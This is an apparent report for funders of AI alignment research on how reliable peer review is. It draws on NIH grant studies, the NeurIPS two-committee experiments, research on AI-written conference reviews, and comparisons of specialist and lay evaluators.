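### How many reviewers a reliable score needs

The Wisconsin panels were small, and each application had only a few assigned reviewers. Some of the same researchers avoided this problem in a larger experiment, reported in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019). In it, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals from 12 areas of research. NIH had funded half at the first attempt and turned down the other half. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, so each proposal received about 26 reviews.

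The researchers estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers, the usual number at NIH, has a reliability of about 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, these figures imply that a single reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.08 and that reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

Suppose two separate groups of three reviewers each choose the best fifth of a large set of proposals. If scores are roughly normally distributed and three reviewers have a reliability of 0.2, the second group will also choose about 28% of the first group's choices, compared with 20% if both groups chose at random. With twelve reviewers in each group, the overlap rises to about 44%.

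Reviewers also scored five aspects of each proposal, and agreed most about the investigator. Three reviewers' scores had a reliability of roughly 0.3 on that question. The applicants' names were invented, so reviewers could not have relied on personal knowledge of them, as they may have in the Australian trial described earlier. A written record is evidently enough to produce some agreement about an investigator.

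Reviewers agreed much less about the importance of the research, and it would take 17 to 21 of them to reach a reliability of 0.5. Non-specialists tend to find importance the easiest part of a proposal to discuss because it requires the least technical knowledge, but even experts judge it very differently from one another.

Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, examined more than 123,700 real NIH applications and found that the score for the approach, or method, was the main predictor of the overall score, followed by significance. In the experiment, both scores had low reliability. NIH's reviewers are probably right to care most about the method, but their overall scores would be more consistent if they rated the researchers instead, and a funder could easily mistake that consistency for better judgement.

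Forscher and colleagues also counted how often critiques used various kinds of words, such as words of praise or criticism. By this measure, different reviewers' critiques of the same proposal had almost nothing in common. Counting words misses a lot, since "the controls are excellent" and "the controls are not excellent" use nearly the same words.

### What range restriction explains

NIH had funded every application in the Wisconsin panels, at least after revision. Reviewers might agree very well about which applications are hopeless, but an experiment that excludes those applications can't show it. This range restriction, described earlier, is the main objection to the low agreement figures.

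Reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals:

reliability = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance).

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across all applications, and each reviewer's score adds noise with a variance of 2. One reviewer's reliability is then 1/3, or 0.33. If a perfect judge kept only the best 18% of applications, the variance in their quality would be only about 0.2. The same reviewers would then have a reliability of 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, even though their scores were no noisier.

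In 2021, researchers measured how consistently reviewers scored 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of about three. Among only the better-scoring two-thirds of applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero. The researchers concluded that a zero in a restricted sample doesn't show that peer review is arbitrary. They added that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, a common statistical method can produce an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is higher.

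Their warning is right, but the fall to zero exaggerates the effect. They selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. An application was included only if its average score was good, so the averages in the selected group were close together even if quality still varied a lot. Asking new reviewers to score the selected applications would be a fairer test. Suppose the funder in the example above keeps the 18% of applications with the highest average across three noisy scores. Because of its mistakes, the selected group would still have about half the original variance in quality, and a new reviewer's scores would have a reliability of about 0.2.

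The Wisconsin estimates of zero and 0.08 are lower than that, although 25 applications are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference. The sample was also less restricted than claimed in the objection, because nine of the applications were versions that NIH had rejected.

The experiment with 412 scientists answers more of the objection. Half of its proposals had been rejected at first, and their original NIH scores ranged from 2.7 to 5.7, compared with 1.4 to 2.7 for the successful ones. Reliability was still very low, and a shortage of reviewers can't explain that, because each proposal had about 26 reviews. But NIH later funded revised versions of all the rejected proposals, so the experiment probably left out most of the really bad ones.

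Reviewers seem to find it easier to agree on weak applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap would arise by chance, because two reviewers who each say yes at random a fifth of the time will often both say no and seldom both say yes.

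The right figure therefore depends on the decision. When the UK fund cut more than 800 applications to 101, it was choosing from nearly the full range, and three reviewers per application could probably have produced a usable ranking. Choosing 60 of those 101 was closer to the task in the Wisconsin experiments, so the ranking would have been far less dependable.

### A larger test in Norway

The newest evidence comes from ordinary grant reviews, not an experiment. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

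These figures are a little below those from the full range of NIH applications and well above those from the Wisconsin experiments. They suggest that grant reviewers have a modest ability to tell applications apart when the pool includes weak ones.

Hesselberg and colleagues also tested whether harsh and lenient reviewers caused the disagreement. Removing every reviewer's general tendency to score high or low reduced it by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement arose from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, which is in tension with the Wisconsin finding that people differ in how they turn weaknesses into scores. Telling reviewers to be stricter or kinder would therefore probably achieve little. The researchers expected clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help somewhat more, and thorough reviews did show about 6% less disagreement than brief ones.

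One of the four funders, the Foundation Dam, had both the smallest differences between reviewers and the lowest reliability. Its reviewers gave most applications similar scores, so two scores were usually close whether they were for the same application or different ones. The difference between close scores and reliable ones may also help explain an apparent exception to the usual findings. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a 2015 study of European Union research grants, found high agreement between reviewers and suggested that the high quality of the proposals was part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores can be close and still give a funder little help in choosing.

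### Whether better scores lead to better results

Researchers have tested reviewers' predictions by comparing NIH scores with what the funded projects later produced. NIH converts scores to percentiles by ranking each application against others the same panel has reviewed, and a lower percentile is better.

A 2015 analysis of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that better scores went with better results. The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, if its percentile was one standard deviation (about ten points) worse:

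| Grants compared | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Same panel and year | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also a similar publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also a similar career, grant history, institution and background | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Grants with worse scores also led to 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1% of their year, and 14% fewer patents. The researchers looked only at funded grants. Funding itself helps people publish, so comparing them with rejected applications would have mixed the reviewers' ability to predict results with the effect of the money.

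Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, percentiles accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If a funder chose half of these grants by percentile, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

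Both results can hold, partly because Fang and colleagues removed the worst-scoring grants. They accept that reviewers have some ability to distinguish good from bad over the full range. The two analyses also describe the same relationship differently. Even among the top fifth, each one-point improvement in percentile went with about 9.6 more citations, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more than grants at the 15th, a large difference when the average grant in the full dataset received 291. But the standard deviation was 574, so a grant at the 15th percentile often did better than one at the 5th, and percentiles were nearly useless for predicting a single grant's citations, though fairly informative about the average of a thousand grants.

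That small advantage can benefit a funder making a thousand grants, but a donor choosing five alignment projects will hardly notice it. The authors suggested that NIH could save effort by identifying the best 20% of applications and choosing among them at random.

An explained variation of 1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If scores predict equally well further down the list and are roughly normally distributed, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.19. Nobody can check this, because NIH did not fund most of the rejected projects. Smaller studies have found both stronger and weaker correlations. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 projects that another American programme had funded out of 2,063 applications. Two earlier studies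 at individual NIH institutes, covering more than 400 and 1,492 grants, found no correlation.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argued that such comparisons are a poor test of peer review. Both worked at NIH's review centre, so they had an interest in the question, but their points are sound. When NIH makes an exception and funds an application with a poor score, it usually has a reason to expect more from it than the score suggests. NIH also asks applicants to fix problems that the reviewers found. If a reviewer correctly spots a fatal flaw and the applicant fixes it, the project may succeed and make the poor score look like a mistake.

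Citations are a doubtful measure of success too, particularly for alignment.

### Past success as a predictor

The 2015 analysis also gives some idea of how much reviewers' predictions depend on track record. Adjusting for applicants' earlier publications and citations reduced the difference in later citations between better- and worse-scoring grants from 19.6% to 15.2%, so more than three-quarters of the difference remained. It shrank because applicants with stronger records tended both to score better and to produce more cited work afterwards.

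The reviewers may have learned something useful by reading the proposals. They also knew who the applicants were, and may have known things about them that a publication list doesn't show, such as which of two co-authors had the ideas. The data can't separate these explanations. Either way, a non-specialist who counts an applicant's papers can reproduce some of what NIH's reviewers contribute, but probably less than half.

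Forscher and colleagues suspected that reviewers in their experiment agreed about investigators because papers and past grants are easy to count. They warned that this could create a winner-take-all system that rewards people for producing many papers and applications rather than for working carefully.

It is especially hard to find out whether such counts predict anything, because funders help to create the records they later judge. Suppose two equally able researchers apply for their first grant, and a funder chooses between them by flipping a coin. The winner hires two assistants and publishes eight papers, while the loser publishes four. The next funder prefers the person with eight papers, who uses the second grant to publish ten more. In that funder's files, track record will have predicted success, even though the two researchers were equally able. Sociologists call this cumulative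 advantage the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have plenty.

Thijs Bol and colleagues compared young scientists in the Netherlands who had narrowly won an early-career grant with others who had narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost identical review scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because people who had missed out stopped applying for other grants.

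A reviewer can correct for some of this by asking what resources each applicant had. Ten papers from someone with a large team and an AI company's computers may be less impressive than two from someone working alone on borrowed machines. Work an applicant did before winning any major funding is also useful, because earlier funding decisions can't have inflated it. Without such information, a reviewer comparing two of the Dutch scientists years later would see one strong record and one weak one, and could easily attribute the difference to talent.

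## Two committees judging the same machine learning papers

Researchers submit much of their experimental alignment work to machine learning conferences, and an acceptance there is one of the easiest parts of a track record for an outsider to interpret. These conferences review full papers, and researchers often rate the best conferences as highly as journals. The organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, have twice had two committees judge the same papers. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

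NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted to its main track in 2025, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Usually three or more reviewers score a paper without knowing who wrote it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and the area chair overseeing the review recommends a decision. More senior chairs then settle borderline cases and try to keep standards consistent.

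### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. Cortes guessed beforehand that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

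The 2021 chairs ran a larger version, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They randomly selected a tenth of submissions and assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split these people at random into two committees, each of which reviewed its own copy of the paper without knowing about the other.

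| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Papers not accepted that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accepted a fraction p of papers at random, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so random decisions would have differed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The actual disagreement rate was about a third lower. In 2014 it was 31% lower than the 37.5% expected from random decisions at an acceptance rate of 25%. A paper that one committee accepted in 2021 had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, about twice the chance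 of an average submission.

The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers. Some authors also tried harder to answer the committee that seemed friendlier, which could have increased the disagreement. But the conference accepted just two of the 50 papers whose authors had commented only on the better-scoring copy, so this probably explains little of it.

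The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59 in 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calculated that this implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer if each committee assigned four reviewers to a paper, or 0.32 if it assigned three. Those figures are close to the ones for grant reviewers facing a full range of applications, so reviewers of finished papers don't seem to agree much more than grant reviewers do, even though they can see the results.

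### What the committees disagreed about

Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts: quality that all reviewers recognised (1.28), each reviewer's general harshness or leniency (0.24), and each reviewer's particular opinion of a paper (1.27). Correcting for harshness or leniency therefore removes less than a tenth of the variation, and about half of what remains comes from reviewers' particular opinions.

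In 2021 the chairs showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. Of those who responded, 48% called the paper borderline, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, so a non-specialist can't assume that someone checked an accepted paper's mathematics.

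Committees also choose some accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight". The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these honours and had only three in common. The other committee rejected 48% of the honoured papers outright, compared with 51% of the ordinary acceptances. An applicant's spotlight is therefore hardly better evidence than a plain acceptance. (The six papers chosen for talks did better, since the other committee accepted all of them, but six is a very small number.)

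Like grant reviewers, conference reviewers are probably better at recognising weak work than at choosing among good work, though the committees' decisions alone are poor evidence for this. When one committee didn't accept a paper, there was an 85% chance that the other didn't either, but the chance would have been 77% if both had chosen at random. The committees honoured few of the same papers partly because the bar was high, which magnifies any noise in their judgements. But if they had been equally accurate at every level, they would have shared about six honoured papers instead of three.

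### Whether the scores predicted citations

The 2014 papers' later citations are better evidence. After seven years, Cortes and Lawrence compared each paper's review score with the logarithm of its citations. They used the logarithm so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace.

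Range restriction explains some of the difference, because accepted papers have similar scores. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the lower three-quarters of papers would imply about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that. So the scores probably predicted citations less well among the top quarter than among the rest, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw correlations.

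Some of the rejected papers became very influential. At least 427 of the 1,264 later appeared elsewhere, many at other leading conferences, and one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Reviewers had also rated their confidence in their own judgement. Among accepted papers, these ratings predicted citations better than the scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite.

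### How much an acceptance should count

Suppose a grant reviewer thinks an unfamiliar applicant has a 25% chance of being a strong researcher. Suppose also that a strong researcher's paper has a 50% chance with any committee and anyone else's has a 15% chance. These are roughly the chances that accepted and rejected papers had with the second committee in 2021. If the decisions are independent, the reviewer should update as follows:

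| What the reviewer learns | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| One paper, rejected at its only attempt | 16% |
| One paper, accepted at its only attempt | 53% |
| One paper, accepted within four attempts | 40% |
| Five papers submitted once each, all accepted | 99% |
| Ten papers submitted once each, five accepted | 91% |
| Twenty papers submitted once each, five accepted | 5% |

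One acceptance is useful evidence but far from decisive, and one rejection should barely change the reviewer's mind. Five acceptances are hard to interpret because a list of publications doesn't show how many submissions were rejected. The last three applicants in the table could have identical lists. A funder can ask how many papers an applicant has submitted in the past three years and how many times each was submitted. The funder can check part of the answer because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) keeps public pages for rejected papers.

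The 99% is also too high for most real applicants. If the same experienced supervisor co-wrote all five papers, the acceptances may mainly reflect the supervisor's ability. "Strong" here only means good at writing papers that machine learning reviewers like, which is weak evidence that the work makes AI safer. Cortes and Lawrence advise against judging individual researchers by counting papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision can change the count a lot.

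The reviews can be more informative than the decision. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers, along with the authors' replies, so a non-specialist can see whether reviewers raised a serious objection and whether the authors answered it. Goldman recommended this kind of indirect evidence.

### Research that no committee has reviewed

Some influential alignment research never goes through a conference. Anthropic publishes much of its work on the internals of neural networks on its own website, and the Alignment Research Center self-published its 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Other researchers post on forums, where they can publish within days and write about ideas that a machine learning committee might consider off-topic.

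Without conference review, an outsider has neither a judgement from people the authors didn't choose nor a known rejection rate to compare it with. Comments on a forum can be more expert than a conference review, but nobody has to write them. A post may attract no criticism because it has no flaws or because nobody qualified read it closely. A laboratory's reputation can't replace independent review, because the laboratory itself chose to publish the work.

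A funder shouldn't assume that an applicant without a conference paper has been rejected, since the applicant may never have submitted one. The funder could pay two specialists to review the applicant's most important report separately, or ask whether anyone outside the applicant's organisation has reproduced the result. For a large grant, this would cost little and provide at least as much information as one conference decision.

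### Growth and AI-written reviews

Conferences have grown much larger since these experiments. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025. Its 2025 chairs thought this growth had made reviewing noisier, partly because they had to recruit more first-time area chairs. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then criticising the paper or staying silent in private discussion.

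Growth in submissions has had a smaller measured effect on disagreement between committees than many researchers assume. NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between the two experiments, but disagreement did not visibly increase. Huang used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, when submissions grew 24-fold. The estimates were between about 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. When committee size was fixed at two, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Roughly two-thirds of that rise occurred because authors withdrew more weak papers, which left a larger share of difficult cases.

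Huang's method probably makes committees look too consistent. In Huang's comparison with the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%. One possible reason is that it relies on final scores, which reviewers can change after reading one another's reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) measures first-round agreement separately, and its results are less reassuring.

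A detector classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used the detector's labels to compare human and AI scores on 8,015 papers that had received both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the better human score about 82% of the time and the better AI score about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human scores were more accurate, because the people making the decisions had seen the scores and may have trusted the human ones more.

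In a separate test on 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Two matching AI reviews may therefore provide little more evidence than one. When an AI model rewrote a paper without improving the research, the paper's AI scores also rose by 0.45 points on average.

The reviewers' ability to recognise weak papers may be most at risk from AI use. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences and found that people who used AI to help write reviews were more lenient towards weaker papers. When the researchers had AI models write whole reviews, the scores were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones.

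*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at another large conference, ICML 2026, that found much smaller effects. Committees accepted 27.0% of papers when reviewers were banned from using AI and 26.5% when they could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, and average scores were almost identical. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the ban than about the effect of AI use. Similar averages also don't show that the reviews were equally reliable, because reviewers can disagree more without becoming harsher or more lenient overall.

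Nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment since AI-written reviews became common. NeurIPS set up a trial for 2026 that randomly assigns volunteers to review each paper without AI, with an AI model they can question freely, or with more structured AI help. Area chairs will rate the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. If the organisers also compare how well reviewers agree under each condition, funders will know better how much to trust an acceptance from 2026.

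## Specialists and outsiders scoring the same work

A funder with an unusual alignment proposal can ask for a review from one of the few people who work on that exact question, a good researcher from a neighbouring area, or a careful reader with no technical training. Studies in which such reviewers judged the same work suggest that specialists are harsher on ideas, kinder to researchers whose work they use, and somewhat better at telling strong applications from weak ones.

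### How distance from a topic changes a score

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease, each by a single author. The organisers gave 142 of the school's researchers 15 proposals each, chosen at random, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. That produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

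About a third of the reviewers had published on the disease, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. For a finer measure of distance, the researchers used the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to medical papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 of the 26,579 keywords. The researchers then counted how often each keyword appeared on a reviewer's own papers and calculated how closely the two lists matched:

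similarity = (p · r) / (|p| |r|),

where p is the proposal's list of ones and zeros and r is the reviewer's list of counts. Suppose a proposal has the keywords insulin, retina and mice. A reviewer with ten papers on insulin in mice gets a similarity of 0.82. One with ten papers on the retina and thirty on asthma gets 0.18. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all the pairings from the closest to the most distant.

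Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. After adjustment for each reviewer's general leniency and each proposal's average score, the most distant pairings of reviewer and proposal scored 0.86 points higher than the closest. That is a large effect, equal to about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the differences between proposals on which reviewers agreed. The scores imply that this standard deviation was about 1.2 points and that a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.2. Two reviewers picked at random would usually differ much less in their distance from a proposal, and the typical effect on their scores would be a difference of about 0.3 points.

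Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for specialists' harsher scores, and the data fit two of them poorly. If specialists were marking down rivals, the harshness would probably be concentrated among the closest pairings of reviewer and proposal, or among novel proposals in a reviewer's own area. Instead, it increased steadily with closeness for nearly all reviewers and was no stronger for novel proposals. If distant reviewers were guessing, their scores should have been more scattered but no higher on average, yet they were higher and no more scattered.

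The researchers' preferred explanation is that specialists see more faults. An idea's attractions are often obvious, while the reasons it won't work can be subtle, so extra knowledge tends to lower a score. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that the other explanations fit worse. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reported a similar pattern in a separate study of peer review, where the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew their fields best.

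Specialists' harsher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and the experiment didn't measure how the research turned out. Ranking proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of everyone's average moved a typical proposal by 32 places out of 150, which Boudreau and colleagues called "staggering". For comparison, two random rankings would differ by 50 places on average. If each proposal's expert score came from one person, ordinary noise could explain the whole 32-place difference, because with a reliability of 0.2, any single reviewer's ranking would differ from the group's by about 34 places.

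The researchers also removed some of the noise from the expert rankings. Among the better proposals, the experts' rankings then differed more from the group's, which the researchers took as a sign that experts notice subtle differences between good ideas. That is suggestive, but a measure of later success would have been far more convincing.

The effect is most harmful when a funder uses close reviewers for some proposals and distant ones for others. A proposal on interpretability will probably go to interpretability researchers, because there are many of them. A proposal on a neglected branch of theory may go to people from other areas, who see fewer of its faults. The funder can reduce this by giving every proposal a similar mix of reviewers, such as one close reviewer and two from neighbouring areas.

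### What happened to novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together on any paper in PubMed, a large database of medical research. This measure detects unusual combinations of subjects, but it misses new ideas within a familiar subject. It also counts a combination as novel even if nobody had tried it because it made no sense.

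Overall, more novel proposals got lower scores. A straight line fitted to the data drops 2.67 points from the least novel to the most novel, but scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth. This analysis used only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, because the researchers needed applicants' publication records. They couldn't assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for those records, the subject, and features such as the proposal's length.

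Reviewers may have misjudged unfamiliar ideas by applying what they knew about familiar ones, or highly novel proposals may really be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues favoured the first explanation but couldn't rule out the second.

In this experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so a funder couldn't have found the novel ones by looking for proposals that split its reviewers. Adding reviewers wouldn't help either if they all make the same mistake. The researchers suggested giving reviewers a measure of each proposal's novelty and reminding them of the funder's goals.

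Sharing scores may make things worse. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments where 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field. If specialists score more harshly, a panel that shares its scores will tend to move towards the specialists' view, even when the outsiders had good reasons for theirs.

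The "outsiders" in the medical school study were still scientists. The reviewers had published 101 papers on average, and Boudreau and colleagues pointed out that their study did not include lay people. The results are a reasonable guide to how an interpretability researcher would review a proposal on control evaluations. They are a much weaker guide to how a donor with no scientific training would review it, since the donor might miss both the faults and the merits.

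### Favouritism and knowledge at NIH

Reviewers at the medical school judged anonymous ideas, but NIH reviewers know whose application they are reading. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied 93,558 NIH applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer probably knows the topic well and may also want it to get more funding.

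Li separated the two effects by comparing applications of different quality. Imagine a graph of the chance of funding against the quality of the application. Favouritism raises the whole line, because it helps good and bad applications alike. Better knowledge makes the line steeper, because it helps good applications and hurts bad ones. In simplified form,

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × closeness × quality,

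where c measures favouritism and d measures the extra knowledge.

This requires a measure of quality for rejected applications too. NIH expects so much preliminary work for its main research grant that applicants often publish the research even when they are turned down. Li used software to find papers each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, then counted the papers' later citations. Little of that work could have depended on winning the grant.

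The other difficulty is that better scientists get cited by more reviewers, so closeness could simply indicate quality. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and typically take the lead on eight to ten applications per meeting, and temporary members, who take one or two. Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence. These applicants had very similar records.

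Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21%. Favouritism accounted for about 0.5 points, as much as an application would gain from being good enough to earn 73 more citations. Close members also brought substantial extra knowledge. Normally, 100 more citations went with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding, but with one close permanent member the increase was 1.09 points, or about 60% more.

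The results are similar when the applications are split by quality. An additional close member raised the chances of the best quarter by roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points and made no detectable difference to the weakest quarter. For weak applications, the member's ability to see faults may have cancelled out their goodwill.

Li then estimated which applications would have won funding if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like other applicants. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports a drop of about 3% for the published study. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) cautiously concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

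A loss of 2% or 3% is small enough that some funders would accept it for the sake of fairness. The calculation also leaves out a possible long-term harm of favouritism. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li raised the possibility that scientists who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications.

The estimate could be too low for alignment. If NIH ignored its closest reviewers, the rest of the committee would still be accomplished scientists in the same broad area. A small alignment funder that excluded everyone close to a proposal might have nobody left who could follow the mathematics. But Li's result doesn't justify letting an applicant's friends vote, because NIH already barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part, and the study therefore measured the value of intellectual closeness only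 among reviewers without those ties.

Using citations to test reviewers' judgment also favors specialists, because the people who will cite a paper are mostly people like them. A specialist may be good at predicting what colleagues will find useful but no better than an outsider at predicting what will make AI safer.

The choice of committee made more difference than whether it included close reviewers. On the median committee, an application one standard deviation better than another was about 6.3% more likely to win. Ignoring close relationships would have reduced that advantage to 4.7%. On a committee at the 75th percentile, the advantage was 13.3%, and on the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. Some of those committees may have been pursuing other goals, such as supporting new investigators.

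Li's close reviewers at the NIH favoured applicants, while close reviewers at the medical school marked proposals down. Specialists may be hard on ideas but inclined to trust people whose work they already use. The studies also may not conflict, because the NIH committees discussed applications openly, and Li measured closeness by citations while the medical school study used shared keywords. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, the adviser who had thought longest about MIRI's topics was the most favourable. This looks more like the NIH pattern, but it is only one case.

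A funder can try to use a specialist's knowledge without being swayed by their preferences. It could ask the specialist for the proposal's specific strengths and faults, with reasons that others can follow, and let people further from the topic decide. Removing the applicant's name might also help, although reviewers in such a small field will often guess it.

### How well complete outsiders predict results

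Some studies have tested people with no relevant training. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 well-known findings. The participants, who included online workers and first-year psychology students, had to say whether each finding had held up when other researchers repeated the study. Fourteen had, so someone who always said yes would have been right 52% of the time.

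The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. The other 110 also saw a statement of how strong the original evidence was, and were right 67% of the time. The statement gave a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect is real than if it isn't, and explained it in words. For example, it described a Bayes factor of 4.6 as moderate evidence.

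The group was more accurate than this when its members agreed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* reports that of the ten findings in which participants had the most confidence, nine replicated. Picking ten of the 27 at random would produce a result that good only about 0.3% of the time. Participants seem to have judged by plausibility, which worked because counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

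Specialists also find this task hard. Researchers predicted that 65% of 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate when asked in a survey, and 70% when trading in a betting market. In the actual replications, 57% did.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared academics' and non-experts' forecasts of an online experiment. Participants in the experiment pressed two keys on a keyboard as fast as they could under 15 incentives, including various rates of pay and psychological nudges. According to Pope in *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn't Always Better*, 208 academics who study decision making forecast the results, as did several hundred students and other non-experts.

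The academics' forecasts were closer to the actual numbers, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. If three incentives produce 1,500, 1,800 and 2,000 key presses, someone who predicts 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 is wrong by 500 every time but has the order right. The academics' advantage would therefore be of little use to a funder choosing among proposals.

Among the academics, rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments weren't associated with accuracy, but the academics' average forecast beat 96% of individual forecasts. A funder with three qualified advisers should therefore hesitate to rely only on the most eminent. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, though, such as the overestimates Bowen found among behavioural scientists.

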